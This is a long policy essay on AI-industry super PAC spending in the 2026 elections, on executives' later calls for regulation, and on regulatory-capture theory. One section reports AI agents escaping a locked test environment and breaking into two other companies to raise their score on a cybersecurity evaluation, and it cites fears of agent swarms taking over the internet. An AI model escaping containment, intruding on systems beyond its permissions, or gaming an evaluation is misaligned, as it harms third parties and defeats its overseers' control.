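Alex Bores, a state assembly member who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, announced in October 2025 that he was running for Congress in the state's 12th district, which covers the middle of Manhattan. The incumbent, Jerry Nadler, was retiring, and the district is so Democratic that the winner of the Democratic primary in June was almost certain to succeed him.

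Bores, a computer engineer, had worked for the data company Palantir and said he left over its work on immigration enforcement. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale donated to Leading the Future, which made Bores its main target. One of the group's first advertisements warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that by 19 February Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm was starting with $450,000 in his support. By early June, his supporters had outspent his opponents by $5.5 million to $4.17 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, also promised $3.5 million, according to *A New York House primary has become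 an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

Bores finished second on 23 June. Micah Lasher, another state assembly member, won with 39 per cent of the vote, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

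Published totals for the race range from under $10 million to $29 million, mostly because the counts were taken on different dates and include different groups.

| Date | Against Bores | For Bores | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $450,000 | The two main networks (Bloomberg Government) |
| Early June | $4.17 million | $5.5 million | All groups that the tracker classed as for or against regulation (Transformer) |
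| 17 June | $7.6 million | More than $10 million | The two networks, without Larsen's promise (Brown and colleagues) |
| 26 June | $8 million | $19 million | The networks and Bores's other AI supporters (Rogelberg) |
| 14 July | $23 million on both sides | | The two networks; $29 million with all AI and technology groups (WYSU) |
| 5 November | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million | The two networks (Stan) |

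The later figures mostly agree. Both the July and November counts put the two networks' spending at about $23 million. Adding the $3.3 million that Larsen's group actually spent gives about $26 million, close to Rogelberg's $27 million. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) also puts the pro-Bores spending at nearly $19 million, from three super PACs. NPR's $29 million is based on a broader definition that includes technology groups. Only the $21.3 million for the two networks in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) does not fit. The Intercept published that investigation in late October, so an early cut-off date cannot explain the difference.

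Brockman, Amodei, investors and employees paid for some of the campaign, and undisclosed donors may have paid for much of the rest. OpenAI has not been shown to have given anything, and Anthropic had barred the use of its donation in elections, so headlines about a war between the two companies simplified who was paying.

Leading the Future could claim to have kept its main target out of Congress, but it didn't celebrate. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, so he was not obviously better for an industry that wanted light regulation. He also had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor he once worked for, and observers had expected him to win.

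Nathan Calvin of Encode argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the attacks had helped Bores. He said Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat. The attacks certainly made Bores famous. But his allies spent more than twice as much as his opponents, so it is impossible to say how much of his rise came from sympathy and how much from $19 million of advertising supporting him.

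Public First also fell short, spending nearly twice as much as its rival on a candidate who lost, although it found the winner's views acceptable. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it elected a champion of AI regulation.

### From the primaries to November

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, by Sledge's count, mostly in competitive contests. Spending on primaries was sensible because in a safe district the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. It was also a good way to avoid attention. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission was the largest AI-related spender in Texas by mid-March, and that some of the industry's advertisements there did not mention AI.

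In several other contests, Leading the Future chose candidates who already looked strong. Fox News reported that it would spend $1.5 million on three Republicans in safe districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. President Trump had endorsed two of them. The group did less well in Illinois, where the AI and cryptocurrency industries together "spent big and lost often", according to Fortune (2026).

The networks then largely stayed out of the fight for control of Congress. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, less than a third of it in competitive races. Public First had spent only $1.1 million, nearly all of it in the previous few days.

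Leading the Future had $34 million in the bank and could have spent more. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". His explanation is plausible, but he is a critic of the industry. The network may also have wanted to avoid making enemies in whichever party won, a common worry for a group that donates to both.

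It made one large exception in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, according to Stan. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the AI money for Graham at nearly $4.1 million, including the groups' spending on her primary runoff. White published a day before Stan, so late filings may explain some of the difference.

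White's race-by-race results show where else AI money went. The table leaves out spending by the cryptocurrency industry, which was much larger in some of these states.

| Contest | AI money | Result for the Republican |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million or $4.8 million for Darline Graham, from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
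| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins, from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson, from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall, at least partly from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary, from Public First | Won |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary, from Public First | Lost |
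| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her in November, from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, from Public First; $977,000 for his opponent, Manny Rutinel, in the primary, from Larsen's group | Lost |

Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, ran an advertisement in Kansas that praised AI and warned that left-wing politicians would try to control it. Guardrails Alliance, a small super PAC supported by technology workers, wants stronger regulation.

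The Republican lost eight of these nine contests, whichever side of the AI debate had helped. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but a Republican it supported in Alabama also lost. The simplest explanation is that 2026 was a very good year for Democrats. Public First's best claim to success is Colorado, where it opposed the incumbent and he lost, but many Republican incumbents lost without any AI group opposing them.

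On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. But such measures tend to reach the ballot where people have already organised against a project and, like the exit polls, they are a poor measure of support for rules on frontier models.

### Why a win rate says so little

Super PACs like to publish the share of their candidates who won, but that figure is almost useless as a measure of what their spending achieved. A hypothetical super PAC that supports 50 candidates in safe seats, each with a 96 per cent chance of winning, should expect 48 of them to win even if its advertisements persuade nobody. If it also spends heavily on ten candidates in close races and only two of them win, it can still expect to report 50 wins from 60 candidates.

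The losses in close races are not much more informative. Suppose those ten candidates each had a 35 per cent chance of winning because their party was unpopular that year, and the money raised it to 40 per cent. The spending would have gained the super PAC half a seat on average. Luck alone could easily change the result by one or two seats, so nobody could tell that effect from no effect by counting winners.

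The super PACs' success rate depends heavily on how it is measured. In the tracker *Election results*, White looked at 88 seats where AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent money in the primaries, and found that they got the result they wanted in 80, or 91 per cent. But only 72 per cent of their dollars went to the winning side. Small amounts spent on near-certain winners raise the first figure much more than the second.

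Critics can also choose convenient figures. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) concludes that most of the two industries' money in competitive races supported losers. On election night, White counted $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing money came from the cryptocurrency industry's attempt to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and without that race, the winning side would have had the larger total. White's figures are good evidence that the Ohio spending was an expensive mistake, but they reveal little about AI super PACs.

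Better evidence would come from comparing candidates who received AI money with similar candidates who did not, or from tracking opinion in a district before and after the advertising began. Votes in the next Congress might be more useful still, because a donation to a senator who was bound to win cannot change the election but may help the donor get a meeting.

The groups also spend money to influence politicians they are not targeting. White told NPR that one new member of Congress would hardly affect AI legislation, and that a victory was more useful as a threat to other candidates. Kovacevich similarly described Leading the Future's message as a warning that politicians who push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become targets. If the threat works, legislators will decide not to introduce some bills, and election results would not show that effect.

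There are some signs that the spending did not work well. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PACs in June and won his race for the state Senate. Six members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after Bores lost. But that bill would override some state laws, which is partly what Leading the Future wants, so the bill's sponsors may have had less reason to fear the group than someone like Bores did.

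The two networks are also closer on policy than their advertisements suggest. Both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online, according to the article on Lieu's website. They disagree most over whether national rules should replace state laws, though Public First mainly objects to removing state laws before adequate federal ones exist. Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto said after the New York primary that the group would support candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", a description that could fit almost any AI bill.

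### What voters thought

An NBC News poll in March, cited by Rogelberg, found that 57 per cent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Currier (2026) quotes a Politico report from May that found broad public scepticism about AI and cryptocurrency. People were most hostile to AI data centres in their own area, which 70 per cent of Americans opposed building in a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center.

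People who dislike AI don't necessarily vote on it. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but ranked 29th, according to Rogelberg. In the November exit polls, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, which suggests that the issue became much more important over the summer and autumn. But the two surveys used different questions, and a voter can call AI a major factor without putting it above prices or health care.

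None of these questions covered support for audits, licensing or replacing state rules with national ones. Brad Carson of Public First Action says voters are "firmly pro-safeguards". He is probably right in general, since people who think a technology is more dangerous than useful are likely to want some control over it. But their answers don't establish public support for any particular bill.

Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling group, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio for Guardrails Alliance, an interested party. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped. But most voters will not know, because super PAC names such as American Mission and Jobs and Democracy do not mention AI, and neither do some of the advertisements.

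Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, but found only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. One of the new advertisements attacked Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina for being backed by an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies, and its count includes advertisements that linked them to the cost of living as well as those about AI. Even so, campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it, so many Democratic strategists must have concluded that this one worked.

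Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats in important races, while the well-funded groups on the industry's side struggled. The advertisements may have contributed to this by drawing attention to AI. Bores told The Intercept that the spending against him had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He had just lost and had an obvious reason to find some good in the result, but the industry's donors were reaching a similar conclusion.

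### The donors' second thoughts

Leading the Future had expected $50 million from the Brockmans, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told The New York Times that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, but it never did. In June Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a private message that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become a distraction. He added that he and his wife had no plans to give more. The public learned of this only on 30 September, when the Times published the message, Stan reports.

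By then OpenAI had tried to separate itself from the network. Ten days before Brockman's message, the company wrote in a blog post that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Brockman had said that his donation was personal and, in May, that he did not agree with all of the super PAC's spending decisions. Some OpenAI employees criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and in July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance.

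Guardrails Alliance claimed that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed Brockman's mind, and his message partly supports that claim. The reason he gave for his regret was the effect on the company, not a change in his views on AI policy. He was also hard to separate from the company in practice. The day before the Times published its report, he had represented OpenAI at the signing of the White House accord.

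Altman made no commitment on AI political spending when Bernie Sanders raised it at their June meeting, according to the senator's spokesman. In early October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, Charles (2026) treated this as an admission of failure.

Altman's October remark was fair, and the general election results supported it a month later. But when he said "not working", he was judging results. Someone who thought it wrong for AI executives to finance campaigns against legislators who regulate them would still object if Bores had lost by 30 points. The remark also came after Leading the Future had spent most of the Brockmans' and Andreessen Horowitz's money, so it did OpenAI little harm.

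By contrast, Anthropic doubled its donation to Public First Action in July. The company argued in its announcement that transparency rules were no longer enough, and repeated its call for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic can make that case to the public without financing a candidate, but it is still paying for a campaign about its own regulation, through a group that does not disclose its other donors.

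Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the elections, more than twice what it spent against Bores. Members of Congress who take up AI legislation in January will know that it can spend this money on the next primaries.

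## Why did the same charge follow the executives' later calls for regulation?

Between July and November 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies asked for much stricter rules than OpenAI had proposed in April, and critics again accused them of writing the rules to suit themselves. Advocacy groups and some Democrats expected rules too weak to restrain the companies, while David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, expected rules so expensive that only the largest companies could follow them.

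### The break-in and the open letter

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). On its first day, 28 July, it had 1,134 signatures from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller laboratories (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow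 automated model development*, 2026). The count later reached 1,324.

The letter was cautious. Its signers were not asking for a slowdown that summer, so a company gave up nothing by signing. OpenAI endorsed it in a statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter alongside lower-ranking employees.

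Another industry letter that month helps explain why some people suspected Anthropic of wanting to shut out competitors. It defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that Anthropic had not signed it. Three days later, the company published its own position, which called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. It also wrote that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". But open models are among the cheapest competitors to the models Anthropic sells, so its warnings about them will always look partly commercial.

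### The September appeals

Amodei called for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the July attack. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

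Dwelling on a rival's accident suited Anthropic, but Amodei also admitted that similar, less severe incidents had happened at his own company. He expected to be accused of regulatory capture, and wrote that Anthropic's support for regulation had already drawn that accusation.

His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators "employee-like access", so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
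2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. It could not take the second step alone, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down* that Amodei therefore asked Washington for a waiver.

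A waiver has a good justification. Suppose two laboratories would both rather slow down than race, but each would lose customers if it slowed down alone. Without an agreement, both will race. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage might lead companies to honor such an agreement, but it also makes a cartel attractive to its members. Customers would have to trust that the companies were delaying dangerous models and not merely expensive improvements, and a government that granted the waiver would need a way to check.

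Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories, which rarely agree, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory safety rules the week before, and on Monday 14 September Altman repeated that he would welcome a federal framework. But he wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. The company was now writing "explicit safety cases" before any training run that it expected to increase capability significantly. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Altman said that the industry's older safety frameworks had focused mainly on the release of finished models and did not cover development.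 The July attack had shown that this was a problem, because the agents did their damage during a test.

By offering to start work without an exemption, Altman addressed one suspicion about Amodei's plan, that safety was an excuse to get one. But his offer also left OpenAI in charge of the arrangement. If a company both writes its safety case and decides whether it is good enough, the public learns little from the fact that the case exists.

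ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported on 15 September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

### Amodei's November plan

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published an early outline of a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline listed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

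Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a new frontier model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) says the government could also have the authority to block a model's training or release. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would have required officials to convince a federal court before using that power.

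Amodei also defended state laws more firmly than the October draft had. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he now wanted any federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. That still leaves room for preemption in the others. Safety advocates' criticism of the draft probably contributed to the change.

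Anthropic adopted a short version of the speed limit. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the delay.

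Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, quotes its two principles in a commentary with the same title (Downes, 2026): the limits should be "evolving", and a company should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each new threshold of capability. OpenAI refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a standard for measuring progress. Downes thought the proposal amounted to having no limits.

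Downes's criticism seems too harsh on the second principle. If a government body judged whether the safeguards were sufficient, companies would need something close to a licence, which Altman had urged Congress in June to reject. If the companies judged the safeguards themselves, Downes would be roughly right.

Other executives were less specific. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

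### How the later plans compare with the blueprint

Like the blueprint, the later proposals were not legally binding, since a company cannot enact a law. They differed from the blueprint in what the executives asked the government to do and in how many details they specified.

| Proposal | Strongest measure on AI safety | Most precise safety term |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, April | Audits of a narrow set of models at some future date, with no power to stop a release | None |
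| Amodei, 12 September | Outside evaluators inside every frontier company | "Employee-like access" for the evaluators |
| Altman, 14 September | A federal framework with consistent safety requirements | A safety case before any training run expected to raise capability significantly |
| Amodei, 30 November | Government authority to block training or release | A wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | Limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people | Perplexity as a standard for measuring progress |

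Amodei's November plan is the strictest of the five, and compliance with it is the easiest to check. An inspector could check whether a company had waited 60 days, but nobody could tell whether it had complied with the blueprint's audits, because OpenAI had not decided which models they would cover. The November plan also applies earlier in development than the audits, which matters because the riskiest use of a new model may be inside the company that built it, long before any customer uses it.

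A law would still have to define a frontier model and specify which agency could block one, both of which the blueprint had left open.

The later calls also omitted the economic half of the blueprint. None of Amodei's five principles concerns jobs, taxes or public ownership, although he lists economic disruption among AI's serious risks and Anthropic had published an economic plan in June. By November the executives' most prominent appeals were almost entirely about keeping control of the technology. That focus is defensible if they think a catastrophe is close, but it meant they were pressing less for the measures that would cost their shareholders most directly.

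### Rules too weak, or rules that keep rivals out

Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed* (2026), published two days after Amodei's first essay, reported in its headline the advocates' objection that billionaires should not be allowed to "regulate themselves". The advocates wanted legislators to listen to independent experts instead. Gold and Wu reported the same day that Democrats and AI safety groups were making a similar complaint about the Senate talks. Noah (2026) agreed with the advocates in The New Republic's *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. He thought Trump was foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

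Events soon gave these critics some support. Seventeen days after Amodei's appeal for regulation, the government's main response was the voluntary White House accord. His appeal had led to self-policing, although he had asked for more than that.

A second New Republic article, *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (Aronoff, 2026), argued that technology executives benefit when people discuss their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies. Much of the coverage had fit that description since April, when The New Yorker asked whether Altman could be trusted. An executive's character matters most when nothing else restrains the company, so with a good inspection regime the public would need to know much less about what Altman feels.

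The attention may not have done much to get the executives the policies they wanted. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in late October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, who were becoming "a monumental political liability".

Sacks had a nearly opposite worry. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they thought it necessary, without asking for anything in return. He wanted product liability, not an approval regime, to discipline AI companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Senator Van Hollen's plan later included liability too, so at least one strict measure has some support on both sides.

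In October, Sacks attacked what he called an "Anthropic-written safety bill". The draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Today's leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Computing power gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year.

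Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially a lab that sells a single family of models. He said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) similarly suggested that the companies may have wanted regulation to "cement their market position and block new competitors".

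Suppose, for example, that risk assessments, audits and evaluators cost every covered company $20 million a year. OpenAI, with annual revenue of about $50 billion, would spend 0.04 per cent of its revenue on compliance. A start-up with annual revenue of $40 million would spend half of its revenue, and might sell itself to a larger company or never train the model.

Congress could fix this fairly easily by raising the threshold or, as the FRONTIER Act would, reserving the expensive duties for companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI development. The start-up in the example would then pay nothing. If Anthropic wanted the rules mainly for safety, it should readily accept such a change. But an exemption might leave some real risks uncovered. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of their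 guardrails.

Sacks's argument is weakest against the speed limit. Anthropic's own version of the limit requires a wait only for models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied this, a laboratory six months behind would not have to wait and would have more time to catch up. A company that wanted to shut out rivals would be unlikely to choose a rule that held back the leaders.

Sacks worked as a venture capitalist before joining the government, and he speaks for the kind of company that venture capitalists fund. His arithmetic may still be right, but he is no more neutral than Amodei. The large companies also disagree with each other. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that Amodei and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have been on opposite sides all year over China and open-source AI. Nvidia benefits when more companies buy chips to build their own models.

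Both fears can come true at once. A law could require every developer to write long safety reports and hire auditors, but give nobody the power to stop a dangerous model. Such a law would burden OpenAI slightly and a start-up seriously, and would do little to protect the public. A law that covered only the largest developers but let the government stop their models would avoid both problems. It would answer Sacks's objection about costs, though not his opposition in principle to approval regimes.

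### What the executives can say in reply

The executives' best reply is that their plans would set their own companies back. Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had paused its training in July. Companies that only wanted good publicity could have published an essay and kept to their schedules, though outsiders can't easily tell how much of a delay a company would have needed anyway.

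The argument from sacrifice is stronger for voluntary steps than for the proposed law. If Anthropic waits alone, its rivals gain on it, but if the law makes every frontier company wait 60 days, they all lose some time and keep their relative positions. Asking for the law is therefore a much smaller sacrifice than following its rule alone, and Anthropic has so far chosen a 14-day wait for itself.

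Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the essay, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The investment firm Wedbush expected the essay to have no material near-term effect on the company's revenue or computing costs. A single day's share price is poor evidence, especially less than two weeks after a stock market debut, but shareholders would probably have reacted differently if they had expected the plan to hurt the company.

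In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI might develop. They estimated that a 60-day wait after each new frontier model would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped that pacing would give "an extra year or two".

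The delay is so short because a company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. For example, suppose a new model would speed up research by 30 per cent. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model would do 60 days' worth of work instead of 78, and they would make up the missing 18 days' worth in about two weeks once they could use the new model. Each wait therefore sets research back by much less than its full length. This reasoning is sound, but the exact estimate of 126 days deserves little confidence because it comes from a single model of a process that nobody has observed.

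Other researchers outside the companies also thought that Amodei had asked for too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since China is nowhere near that far behind, he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's 14-day offer to slowing down to 85. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone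 does their job.

These critics do not sell AI models and would gain little from rules that shut out start-ups, so they make it harder to believe that executives invented the danger to protect their market share. But they also strengthen the advocates' complaint, because they think even the strictest plan from a chief executive is far too mild.

VandeHei and Allen cite a report from late November that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Some want to stop training new ones. Staff at such companies often hold shares, so they could lose a lot of money if training stopped, which makes their warnings more credible. Amodei confirmed part of the report when he disclosed the delay and wrote that Anthropic had also pushed back its release schedule. The employees' fears support the case for regulation, but they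 don't show that their employers have proposed the right kind.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative magazine National Review, reported that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Sacks did respond coldly, but other laboratories had backed a slowdown in September and called for limits of their own on the day of the second essay. Congress, whose opinion matters most, had passed nothing. VandeHei and Allen wrote that eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first appeal with "no new laws, no real enforcement".

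The executives can fairly say that they have not captured a regulator, because none exists. No start-up has paid for an audit under Amodei's plan, so the harm Sacks predicts is still hypothetical. But the advocates' complaint applies even if no law passes. While Congress does nothing, the companies get credit for asking for regulation and continue to train and sell their models under rules they mostly set themselves.

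## When does company advice become regulatory capture, and what guards against it?

Company advice becomes regulatory capture when it turns a rule away from the public interest and towards the company's own. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture to include the content of a law as well as its enforcement. AI companies could therefore capture a federal law while Congress was still drafting it, before any regulator existed.

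The definition also requires "intent and action" by the industry. Benefiting from a rule is not enough to show capture, because good rules also benefit some companies. Carpenter and Moss accept that this strict definition will miss some real cases. But they think it is far more common to see capture where there is none, and that people often allege it based on a plausible story.

### How industries get the rules they want

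The economist George Stigler gave the theory its best-known form in 1971. He argued that industries generally obtain regulation for themselves and shape it mainly to their own advantage. The state can do things that companies cannot, such as keeping out new competitors by law, and politicians get votes and money in return. A few companies with a great deal to gain also find it easier to organise than millions of customers who each lose a little.

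Stigler told researchers to infer a law's purpose from who gained and who lost. Roger Noll, another economist, pointed out that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss give the example of American limits on cotton dust in factories. Once the large textile firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and one economist concluded that they liked the barrier to newcomers. But the rule may also have survived because the public supported it, or because changing any federal policy is hard. OpenAI's praise for state safety laws that had already passed could have a similar range of explanations.

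In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described alliances of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, profited from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to do what the bootleggers wanted.

On AI, safety campaigners would be the Baptists and a large developer that can easily afford audits would be the bootlegger. AI safety organisations supported the Illinois audit law, and so did OpenAI and Anthropic. The theory fits opponents of strict rules just as well. Investors who would lose money from such rules finance Leading the Future, and people who sincerely believe in free markets supply the arguments. Yandle's theory helps explain why a law passes, but it doesn't show whether the law is good. Sunday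 closing laws, for example, may have been good for people's health regardless of who profited from them.

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying information and labour that a small congressional office lacks. Suppose one senator wants compulsory audits and another wants to protect developers from lawsuits. If companies send lawyers to help only the second senator, that senator's bill will probably be ready first. Nobody has changed their mind or taken a bribe, so a researcher who looked for switched votes would not detect the companies' influence.

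Legislators need a lot of outside help on AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, and in AI those people mostly work for the companies that would be regulated.

The political scientist Nolan McCarty reached a more forgiving conclusion about complex industries. Moss and Carpenter explain his reasoning in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the last chapter of their book. A regulator who depends on companies for information may seem to favour them even while trying to serve the public. Such regulation may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

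Stigler was mainly concerned with companies that wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter think companies now more often press for weaker rules or none at all, which they call corrosive capture. David Sacks accused Amodei of the kind Stigler described, while the advocates who feared that AI companies would police themselves were worried about corrosive capture.

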